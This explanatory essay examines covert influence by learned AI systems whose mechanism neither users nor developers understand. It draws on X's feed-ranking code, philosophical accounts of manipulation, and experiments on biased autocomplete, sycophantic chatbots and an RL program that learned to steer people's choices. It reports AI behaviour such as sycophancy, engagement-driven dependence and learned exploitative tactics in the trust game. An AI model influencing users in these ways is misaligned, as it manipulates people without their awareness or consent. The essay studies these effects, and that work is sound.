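# Awareness of AI influence whose mechanism neither users nor developers understand

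## Learned systems, influence on people and the test of covertness

Recommender systems are programs that select and order posts, videos or products for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Both recommender systems and chatbots can influence people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which changes to recommender systems altered users' moods, beliefs and preferences. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large number of experiments in which AI-generated content shifted people's opinions. The developers of either kind of system, meaning the people and the company that design, train and run it, set up a training process that produces the rule for picking each output, but they do not write that rule themselves.

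A common idea about manipulation is that it influences people in ways they are not aware of. One test for such hidden influence is to imagine that the person knew all about it and ask whether they would object. With a trained system, perhaps nobody has the knowledge this test requires.

### How a feed learns its ordering

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its For You feed, which makes the feed a convenient example. As X (2026) describes the system, it first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model then takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. Liking, replying, clicking and lingering on the post are among them, and so are blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies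 each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by the same author, the highest-scoring posts go into the feed.

The weights make a large difference. When Twitter released an earlier formula in 2023, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, worked out from an accompanying file that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 20% and 0.4%. Counting only those two actions, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.32, and B scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 27 × 0.004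 = 0.208. Post A ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it. Platforms change such weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out, but an engineer can always look up the current ones.

The probabilities come from a large mathematical function whose output depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers run the function on records of past sessions, each showing a user's history, a post the user saw and whether they replied. For each record, the function outputs a probability, and a training program compares it with what the user did, then adjusts the parameters so that the estimate would have been a little closer. Developers don't specify which features of a post should matter. In the past, an engineer might have written a rule that favoured posts with photographs or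 posts from close friends. X writes that it has removed every such hand-made feature, along with most of its rules of thumb, and relies on the model to learn relevance from what users do. Any regularities the model uses exist only in its parameters.

Such a process produces a learned policy, a rule for choosing outputs that comes from training and that nobody wrote by hand. A feed usually mixes learned and written parts (X's filters against duplicates and muted keywords are ordinary code), so a person can read the whole scoring formula and still not know why one post has a higher chance of a reply than another. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that the release did not give outsiders the training data or the final model. X has since added a small pre-trained model that anyone can run, but running it yields scores without the reasons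 for them. Carroll and colleagues point out that designers, too, do not fully understand how their own black-box models behave, and that this behaviour may include manipulative strategies.

Developers can therefore write an objective without knowing what strategy the system will learn. "Maximise watch time" specifies only how to score results, and very different behaviours may score well. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours, though nothing in the objective refers to sunk costs. They also discuss angry posts and clickbait, which companies have had to explicitly demote in their rankings. That is consistent with rankers having learned to favour such material, though the supply of angry posts and the way they spread through networks could partly explain their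 prominence.

The time horizon of the training objective also matters. A recommender trained on the next click gets no credit for later effects on the user, but one trained on visits over the coming weeks may be rewarded for showing a post that changes the user. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues noted that several platforms were considering longer horizons, originally in part to reduce clickbait, and warned that this would allow slow strategies that are harder to detect. Short-term rankers may be under similar pressure, because a company that keeps retraining and adjusting its models, and keeps whichever version does best for the business, may select for versions that change users profitably, whether or not anyone at the company intended this.

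Chatbots pick up habits in a comparable way. Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers typically use reinforcement learning from human feedback: they collect people's judgements of its answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the second model. An answer can win approval by sounding sure as well as by being right. Carroll and colleagues conjecture that language models often seem authoritative when they are wrong because a confident tone may have fooled the raters. Bengio and colleagues also say only that current training methods may reward models for manipulating users, but they cite multiple studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement, including some companion chatbots, fostered psychological dependence.

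### Why definitions of manipulation mention covertness

A system can influence people without manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it did not change what students believe. A definition of manipulation therefore has to exclude teaching and honest argument, and many writers do this by requiring that the target cannot see the influence.

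The best-known version of the covertness test comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which describes manipulation as hidden influence. It defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. The second condition rules out a large red "sale" sign, even for shoppers who have never thought about it, because a moment's thought would be enough to notice its influence.

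Susser and colleagues argue for the importance of hiddenness by comparing manipulation with persuasion and coercion. Persuasion offers people reasons, and coercion takes away their acceptable options. Morally the two are nearly opposites, yet both happen in the open. People live with countless influences without constantly feeling manipulated, because they can usually notice an influence and allow for it before deciding. Hidden influence prevents them from doing this, which is why people who discover it afterwards feel "played". Susser and colleagues apply this to a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and the rest above or below. They find the arrangement plausibly manipulative because it attempts to work outside the diner's awareness, though they add that the benefit might still justify it. A nutrition label, which also aims at healthier choices, does not strike them as manipulative.

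Carroll and colleagues apply this tradition to cases in which no human sets out to manipulate anyone. They find that definitions of manipulation draw on four factors: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when changing people would increase the reward a system receives in training. They treat a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which excludes accidents without making any claim about machine minds. They assess harm by comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise, and concede that this brings in disputes about which changes are good for people. They define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.

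The "how" in that definition sets a demanding standard for awareness, since someone may know that a feed exists and that the company behind it wants their attention, yet be unaware of how it is changing them. Carroll and colleagues ask how unaware a person must be, and doubt that any answer holds in every context, since people may be ignorant of a system's decision procedure, of its training or of the fact that it is operating at all. They add that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because people understand so little about them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also treats hiddenness as a matter of degree, but emphasizes whether a system pursues a goal that nobody has told its users about, and that they never agreed to and have no cause to suspect. By that standard, a company could remove much of the covertness by announcing what its feed is for, even if it could not explain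 how the feed achieves it.

Some writers would drop the requirement that manipulation be covert. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls covertness inessential because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what is going on. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) bases its definition on whether an influence deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects to accounts that rest on trickery because they presuppose intentions that AI systems are generally thought to lack. In response to cases like Tarsney's, Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, and argue that people can take it into account once they notice it. This seems less convincing for advertising, since recognising a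 jingle for what it is does little to get it out of one's head. But even if Tarsney is right that manipulation can be open, covertness remains a problem in its own right, because people cannot consent to an influence they are unaware of and may fail to resist one they do not want.

### The disapproval test

If covertness comes in degrees, it would help to have some way of telling when there is enough of it to worry about. Carroll and colleagues come close to supplying one. If a person is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it, they argue, it is persuasion. If the person is aware and does not assent, it is coercion. (The second claim is doubtful. On the definition of coercion that they cite, the coercer cuts a person's acceptable options down to one, and somebody who sees through an advertisement and resents it has as many options as before.) A person who is unaware is in no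 position to assent or refuse. One can still ask what they would say if they knew, and this gives the disapproval test:

> An influence on a person is covert if the person would object to it once fully aware of it.

This form of the test is a reconstruction from Carroll and colleagues' remarks on awareness and assent. It is a counterfactual about what would be true if the person were fully aware. The word "once" implies that the person is not fully aware at present. Without that condition, a rude demand made to someone's face would count as covert. As a complete criterion, the test would also be narrower than Carroll and colleagues' definition. For example, a woman whose friends are steering her towards her own surprise party is unaware of how they are doing it, so their influence is highly covert by the definition, but the test does not count it as covert if she would be delighted to learn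 of it.

Two published proposals use a similar counterfactual test. Tarsney's asks what a person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has all the available information relevant to a choice and adequate time to think. Tarsney counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet, so undiscovered facts don't count. Tarsney also doesn't assume that she reasons well. These limits are meant to let researchers put real people in roughly such conditions and see what they endorse, instead of relying on a philosopher's view of what they ought to think. However, the person is judging her choice and not the influence on it, so she might be happy to have bought a bicycle and still be furious about how the shop got her to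 buy it.

The other proposal is closer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, treats it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it expects the person "to be upset about if they learned about it". The person would object to the influence itself, as in the disapproval test. However, Anthropic offers this as a heuristic for recognizing manipulation more than as a definition of covertness. The heuristic also presupposes that there is something definite for the person to learn.

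Someone can explain a cafeteria's influence to a diner in one sentence: the salad is at eye level because people tend to take what they see first. The diner can then say whether they mind.

### A feed that works for no reason anyone can name

Nobody could write that sentence in the following invented case. A company trains its feed to bring users back the next day, and training produces a new way of ordering posts. To test it, the company randomly assigns one million users to the old ordering and one million to the new. The next day, 60% of users with the old ordering return, compared with 61% of those with the new one. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 percentage points in groups of this size, so the effect is real. It amounts to about 10,000 additional returning users among the million who got the new ordering.

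The engineers then try to see what the new ordering does differently. It does not favour angry posts, posts from friends, or stories that break off before the end, and each user's feed looks ordinary. The engineers have the objective, the code and every parameter, and they know the size of the effect. But they cannot describe the influence mechanism, which is how this ordering of posts causes more people to open the app the next day.

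Suppose the company tells its users plainly that it trained the feed to bring them back, that the training raised the average chance of returning by one percentage point, and that nobody knows how. A user who understands this message knows nearly everything the engineers know. That user may count as fully aware of the influence, in which case the disapproval test can go ahead. But if full awareness requires knowing the mechanism, no user or engineer has it, and it is unclear whether the test then classifies the feed as covert, classifies it as not covert, or gives no result.

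## What a person can be aware of when influenced

Whether users who have read the company's message are "fully aware" depends on what they need to be aware of. They can know at least five things: that a system is operating, that it influences them, its objective (the result its developers trained it to produce), how the influence works, and what the influence changes.

For short, these are awareness of the operation, the influence, the objective, the mechanism and the effect. People don't have to reach these levels in order, although someone who doesn't know that a system exists will hardly know anything else about it. The engineers in the invented case have measured the effect but cannot describe the mechanism. A shopper may understand why prices end in 99 and still wrongly believe that the trick doesn't work on them.

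### Subliminal stimuli and subliminal techniques

*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) separates some of these levels to interpret a phrase in a draft of the European Union's AI Act. It begins with a narrow definition, which follows the usual meaning of "subliminal" in psychology. On this definition, a subliminal technique aims to influence people's behaviour with a stimulus that is strong enough to affect what they do but too weak for them to notice. In one experiment the paper describes, drivers received information about their energy consumption through vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. The data suggested that they drove more economically, including those who reported no vibrations.

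A feed does not do this, since users see every post. Bermúdez and colleagues think most worrying uses of AI are like this, so they propose a broad definition. It applies to techniques that aim to influence people's behaviour in ways likely to leave them unaware of (1) the attempt, (2) how the influence works, or (3) its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and beliefs. Clause 1 roughly combines the operation and the influence, while clauses 2 and 3 correspond to the mechanism and the effect. The objective has no clause of its own, though anyone who recognises an attempt to influence them presumably has some idea of its purpose.

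A technique meets the definition if people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, its mechanism or its effects. Bermúdez and colleagues require awareness of all three because people can correct an action that goes against their values only if they notice the mismatch, although noticing it does not guarantee that they will succeed. Anyone who uses such techniques should therefore give people the opportunity to learn about all three.

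By this definition the invented feed is subliminal, since its users have no way to find out how it works. Bermúdez and colleagues include a similar case, in which a company develops messages through repeated A/B testing, showing different versions to different groups and keeping whichever does best. They point out that users would tend not to know how such messages work. The company might not know either, in which case it could not give users the opportunity they are supposed to have.

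The definition may also cover much innocent influence, since few teachers could say exactly how they get a bored class interested. Bermúdez and colleagues can accept some of this because they do not regard every subliminal technique as wrong. They care whether a technique impairs people's capacity to decide for themselves and risks harming someone. But the label "subliminal" then applies to many influences that are no cause for concern.

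### What a watchful person could unmask

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, asks what people should be able to notice for themselves when they are nudged. A nudge presents options in a way that steers people's choices without removing any option or changing the incentives much, as when a cafeteria puts salad at the front of the line. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in their book *Nudge*, defend nudges but reject subliminal images, even if a government announced that it was using them. Bovens tries to explain how subliminal images differ from the nudges they defend.

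When a government announces that it uses a certain type of influence, it provides what Bovens calls type interference transparency. A government could announce its nudges and its subliminal images equally well, but they differ in what Bovens calls token interference transparency, the ability to recognise each instance. Diners can see that somebody has put the salad first. If the government spliced pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, viewers could not spot them without special equipment.

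Nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them, so a sign explaining why food was arranged a certain way might make the arrangement less effective. Bovens therefore requires only that a watchful person be able, in principle, to recognize each nudge, identify the intention behind it and blow the whistle if the government has gone too far. Experts with the right equipment could do this for subliminal images, but Bovens thinks it important that ordinary people could decide to become watchful themselves, particularly those who never agreed to the policy.

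This requirement assumes that someone can recognise the influence. A watchful diner can recognise the cafeteria's influence because the arrangement is visible and people have learned that diners favour what they see first. The invented feed's arrangement is just as visible, and the company has told users that the ordering tends to bring people back. But users can't find out which posts or positions have that effect, however closely they look, and the engineers couldn't identify them either. By contrast, the right equipment would at least reveal a subliminal image.

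Knowing that every session uses the new ordering does not seem enough for users to recognise each instance of influence. Bovens compares permission to use subliminal images to a blank cheque, because citizens could only hope that the government would not slip in advertisements for itself before the next election. Users of the feed are in a similar position. Even those who are happy to come back tomorrow cannot tell whether the ordering brings them back with interesting posts or by leaving them slightly anxious about what they might miss.

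People can sometimes resist an influence they don't understand. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, dispute the common assumption that making a nudge easy to resist requires making it transparent. A user who opens the app only on Saturdays resists the feed without understanding it, but also loses whatever was good about it on the other six days. To discount the influence and keep the rest, the user would need to know which parts of the feed carry it.

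The table applies the five levels to the feed and to two more familiar influences: a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out, and an advert that a retailer words to suit each viewer's predicted personality.

| What a person could know | Pension default | Personality-targeted advert | Invented feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Yes, from the form | The advert is visible, the targeting is not | Yes, on opening the app |
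| Influence | Yes, after a moment's thought | Yes, since adverts exist to influence people | A guess, until the company reports its test |
| Objective | More saving | More sales | Return visits, if the company says so |
| Mechanism | People put off paperwork | Only if the retailer explains the targeting | No, because nobody knows it |
| Effect | Enrolment with and without the default | Sales with and without targeting | One percentage point on average |

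The advert comes from an experiment by Matz and colleagues that Bermúdez and colleagues describe. Facebook users whom a program had classed as extroverts saw a make-up advert with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", while those it had classed as introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Adverts that matched the predicted personality led to 50% more purchases than untargeted ones, though other researchers have questioned the study's methods. A customer might know that the advert had persuaded her to buy a lipstick without knowing that the retailer had chosen the line for people like her. The retailer could tell her that in one sentence. This wouldn't explain why matched lines sell better, but it would give her something specific to object to, which the company behind the feed can't give its users.

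### How well people notice influences on themselves

Bovens's watchful person has to be good at noticing influences. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people are often bad at this. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

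People also report influences that do not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own reactions by judging which causes would be plausible, not by observing the actual cause. Their explanations are therefore likely to be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as with a friend's recommendation, and wrong when it is neither. An ordering of posts with no pattern that anyone can describe would give people very little basis for such a judgment.

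Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. However, their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. They discovered the position effect by accident, while trying to manipulate how the garments smelled, and could only guess at its cause. They suggest that shoppers may be used to looking around before they commit themselves, which favours whatever they see last. Like the engineers with their feed, the psychologists knew that there was an influence and how large it was, but not how it worked.

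That guess suggests a defence of the shoppers. A shopper might work from left to right and switch to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. If none did, the shopper would choose the pair on the far right without ever thinking "I want the one on the right", and could honestly deny that position was the reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment misunderstand what introspection is supposed to report.

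Other psychologists doubt the wider idea that hidden causes control much of our decision-making. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), review three bodies of research that looked for unconscious factors. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) summarise them as denying that research has established any significant role for unconscious influences on decisions. They agree if "unconscious influences" means an intelligent unconscious that does our thinking for us, but they warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences at all. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence for unconscious influences is only as good as the questions researchers use to measure awareness, but they think Newell and Shanks understate what that evidence shows.

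Much of this dispute concerns what was in people's minds when they chose. A simpler test of covertness is whether people can identify an influence that researchers detect by comparing their choices. The shoppers could not identify it, even if they knew their own reasons perfectly well.

The evidence is weakest for the stimuli in the narrow definition. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) describes a famous 1996 experiment in which people walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. A 2012 replication with more participants and automatic timing found no such effect. The words were visible in any case, and only their influence was supposed to be unconscious. For truly subliminal advertising, an older meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.059 with consumers' choices, or about a third of one percent of the variation. Bermúdez and colleagues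 also report that the effects of subliminal stimuli, if they exist, tend to vanish within a tenth of a second. As Replication Index points out, an AI system hardly needs such stimuli, because it can flatter, frame and select information in plain sight.

### Writing assistants with opinions

People can see the text that autocomplete suggests. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favor one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

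Several members of that team and Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, according to Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from a language model that the researchers had instructed to favour such tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing.

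On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the model's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. A list of the arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in them cannot fully explain the shift. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. This comparison is less reliable because these people were not randomly selected, but if they rejected the suggestions because they disagreed with them, the true shift may have been larger than it appears.

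The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had recorded everyone's opinion weeks in advance. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change.

Few participants noticed the assistant's influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. An older experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, suggests why a change in one's own views can be hard to notice. People wrote essays against their own views, and the researchers led them to believe that they had done so freely. The writers'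 attitudes moved towards what they had written. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions as their old ones.

Warnings did not help either. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they began to write and others straight afterwards, but neither group shifted any less. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

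People who were warned beforehand knew that the assistant was operating and that it was pushing a view. They did not know the mechanism, and the researchers could not have told them, because they had not designed the experiments to identify it. Williams-Ceci mentions three possibilities: people may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to call to mind. Nobody has yet tested whether people who know the right explanation would resist the influence better. Williams-Ceci hopes that finding it will lead to effective interventions. The experiments measured only the short-term effects of an assistant that the researchers had deliberately biased.

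### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on its effects, with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

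Participants who used the agreeable version of the chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who used the disapproving version, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap may exist because the disapproving version made people doubt themselves.

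These people almost certainly noticed that the chatbot agreed with them. But many seem not to have realised that it would have agreed whatever they had done, since they often described it as objective, fair or honest. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that participants mentioned objectivity about as often with the disapproving chatbot. These remarks suggest that people can mistake a one-sided chatbot for an impartial one whichever side it takes, but they do not show that people saw agreement as a sign of objectivity.

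Another of the experiments tested whether people are influenced less when they know that the adviser is an AI. The researchers gave 801 people a written dilemma and an AI's reply to it, telling some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought they were reading an AI's advice trusted it less and rated it lower. Yet sycophantic replies changed their judgements of the conflict about as much as they changed the other group's, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference. The researchers propose warnings about sycophancy itself but did not test one.

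### What users can still find out

Users can still learn a good deal about an AI system when its developers do not understand how it influences people. They can know that it is operating, and the developers can tell them its objective, since the developers chose it. They can also learn that it influences people, and by how much on average, if somebody publishes an experiment that measured this. It is much harder for users to establish what the system has changed in them personally. Introspection is unreliable, and even someone who had written down their opinions in advance could not be sure that the system had caused a later change.

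People seldom discover through introspection how an influence works on them, even when others understand it. They learn about the endowment effect, for example, because psychologists have studied it and written about it. Nobody can explain the invented feed's influence to its users, so they cannot learn its mechanism.

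## What developers do not know about their systems' influence

The engineers behind the hypothetical feed cannot explain how it influences people. This condition, called developer opacity, can come from three gaps in their knowledge, and research that closes one may leave the others open.

In a model gap, nobody knows what the model has learned to respond to. The new ordering ranks one post above another because of something in the posts and in each user's history, but the engineers cannot say what.

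Developers who learn what their system is doing might still face a response gap, which means not knowing why an output changes people. Suppose engineers discover that a feed's new ordering tends to place a slightly dull post just before a funny one. This might bring people back because the contrast makes the funny post memorable, or because the dull posts get them to put the phone down before they are sick of the feed. The engineers could not tell which by looking inside the model, because the answer depends on the users.

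An adaptation gap exists when developers don't know how a model and its users change in response to each other. A month after a company launches a model that orders posts, for example, users have grown used to the new ordering and click on different things, writers have noticed which posts do well, and the company has retrained the model on the results. An explanation of the model's influence that was correct at launch may now be wrong.

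A response gap can occur without AI. Nisbett and Wilson found that position affected which stockings people chose, but they could only guess why. Methods for naming the concepts a model has learned would not have helped them. With such methods, the invented company would learn why its feed showed a post, but not how the post affected the person who read it.

### Secrecy, lack of training and expert ignorance

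In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three reasons an algorithm may be opaque. A company may keep it secret, the people it affects may lack the technical training to understand it, or it may work in a way that even experts cannot follow. If the invented company were hiding a rule that favours cliffhangers, a leak would expose it. A friend who programs could explain the rule if the company had published it as code. Neither would help with the feed as described, because its developers have full access and the right training and are still puzzled.

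When a company says nobody knows how its feed works, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether that is true, the company is keeping a secret, or it has never investigated.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that experts can have about a system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on the actual hardware and data. Experts can have any one of these without the others. For example, courts use programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, often from records of past arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, the estimates will be skewed, and nobody could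 discover this from the code alone.

Creel adds that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the training and the learned policy that the training produces. Someone could work through every calculation a small neural network performs on a single input and arrive at the correct output without learning why the network gets such cases right or how much each part contributed. The invented engineers likewise lack functional transparency about the learned policy.

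Creel's three forms of transparency all concern the computer system, so even together they would close only the model gap. That is enough for the scientists Creel has in mind, such as physicists who want to know why a program discarded a particle collision, but an explanation of influence must also cover the people who see the output.

### Twitter's political amplification

When Twitter introduced its ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random group of users, including nearly two million daily users, on a chronological one. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group to find out whose tweets the ranking favoured. They compared how far tweets by elected politicians in seven countries, posted between April and August 2020, spread in each group. If a party's tweets reached 3% of people with the ranked timeline and 2% of people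 with the chronological one, for instance, the ranking amplified them by 50%. In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified tweets from the mainstream right more than those from the mainstream left.

This result concerns what people saw, not how it affected them. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) summarises a later experiment on X, which suggests that the feed can also shift opinions. Twitter could not explain the amplification it had identified. It wrote that why it was happening was "a significantly more difficult question to answer" because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform.

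The platform's developers therefore did not know what the model had learned or how people had adapted to it. The model may have learned to favour a style of writing that was more common on the right. Right-wing politicians may have had keener followers, whose likes and replies trained the model to predict more engagement with their tweets. Politicians may also have changed how they wrote after seeing which tweets did well. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because both groups of readers, including the one with the chronological timeline, saw tweets by politicians who may have adapted to the ranking.

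Twitter said that amplification would be a problem if it resulted from how the company had built the algorithm rather than how people interacted with it. This distinction is hard to apply to a learned algorithm, because the company trains it on people's interactions. If a party's supporters click "like" more readily and the model learns to rank that party's tweets higher, both descriptions seem to fit.

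The company said it needed to analyze the causes further, and that finding them was part of its machine-learning ethics team's job. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, it laid off most of that team, which had not yet published an explanation.

### What X's published code reveals

Companies can reduce secrecy by publishing their code. X released the code for its For You feed in January 2026 and added to it in May and August. X (2026) described the January model code as an example, representative of its internal model except for some optimisations for scale. Several outsiders listed what was missing from the published code. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, examined the January release, Aras went through the May version file by file in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, and an anonymous guide, *What's missing*, covers the August version.

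| Release | What X published | What outsiders found missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The steps that collect, score and filter posts, and example code for the model | The values of the scoring weights, the trained model, the training data and the advertising code |
| May 2026 | A small trained model, code for placing adverts and software that classifies posts | A helper module without which part of the code will not compile, and the classifiers' prompts |
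| August 2026 | The values of the scoring weights | The live model's parameters, the classifiers' prompts and the advertising auction |

Readers can now learn a good deal about what X wants from its feed. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the August code, the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not counts, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. If the model gives a user a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about as much as it would gain from a 47% chance of a like. The weight for reports is large partly because reports are rare.

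The code also contains rules that people at X wrote. When the user and the author of an original post follow each other, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20, so a 2% chance of a reply adds 0.4 points to the post's score instead of 0.1. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. X's statement that it has removed every hand-made feature therefore applies only to what goes into the model, and people still shape the feed through these rules. Readers of the code can see that X wants friends to talk to each other, and can object to that.

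It is much harder to learn from the code which posts the model favours. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* argues that the trained model could demote posts with links although no line of code penalises them. This could happen if, say, people who follow a link leave the app and so rarely come back to like the post. X's engineers could test this on the live model by adding links to otherwise identical posts and comparing its predictions, but outsiders have only the small model, which may have learned something different.

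Secrecy still explains some of what outsiders cannot find out. But John Thickstun, a researcher quoted by Dataconomy, believes that X's own engineers also understand less of how the system makes decisions as neural networks take over more of the work. The test with links would show them one thing the model responds to, but only because someone had already suspected that links mattered. The engineers in the invented case have no possible causes left to test.

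The code contains almost nothing about the response gap. It shows how much value X assigns to a reply, but not how replying more often affects a person. Outsiders have had to study this with users. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on research concluding that the feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. Nobody could learn this from a scoring formula, because it depends on what people want to see as well as what they click.

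### A program that learned to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had more success in explaining a learned strategy. They built programs that learned to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. For each task, they first trained a neural network to imitate human players, using records of people doing the task under ordinary conditions. A second program then practised on the imitation, because practising on people would have taken far too long. Reinforcement learning strengthened the actions that moved the simulated choices towards a target. Finally, the researchers tested the second program on volunteers.

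In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, one on the left and one on the right, and a smiley face appeared when they earned a reward. Before each choice, a program set which squares would give a reward. It was meant to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

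To find out how the program did this, Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against the imitation and looked at when it assigned the rewards. The program began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the simulated player had settled there, it assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most went unseen. If the player strayed, the program briefly rewarded the target square more often. For some simulated players, who tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back, it put a reward on the other square immediately after they left it.

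In another task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 rounds. The program controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. It raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7, partly by moving more rare shapes towards the end, when people in the ordinary version had been more likely to make errors. The comparison left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result may not apply to the least attentive people.

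The third task was a game about trust. In each of ten rounds, a volunteer received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the program. The researchers tripled the investment, and the program chose how much to pay back. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, began with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version trained to equalise the two players' earnings, though the equalising version did produce a smaller gap between them.

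Nobody had written these tactics, so the model gap was open when training ended. The simulations closed much of it, which is a good reason not to assume that a system opaque to its developers will stay that way. But this was a favourable case, because the program in the task with the squares had only four possible outputs in each round, and the researchers could run a simulated player thousands of times. A feed, by contrast, has to order thousands of posts for each of millions of people.

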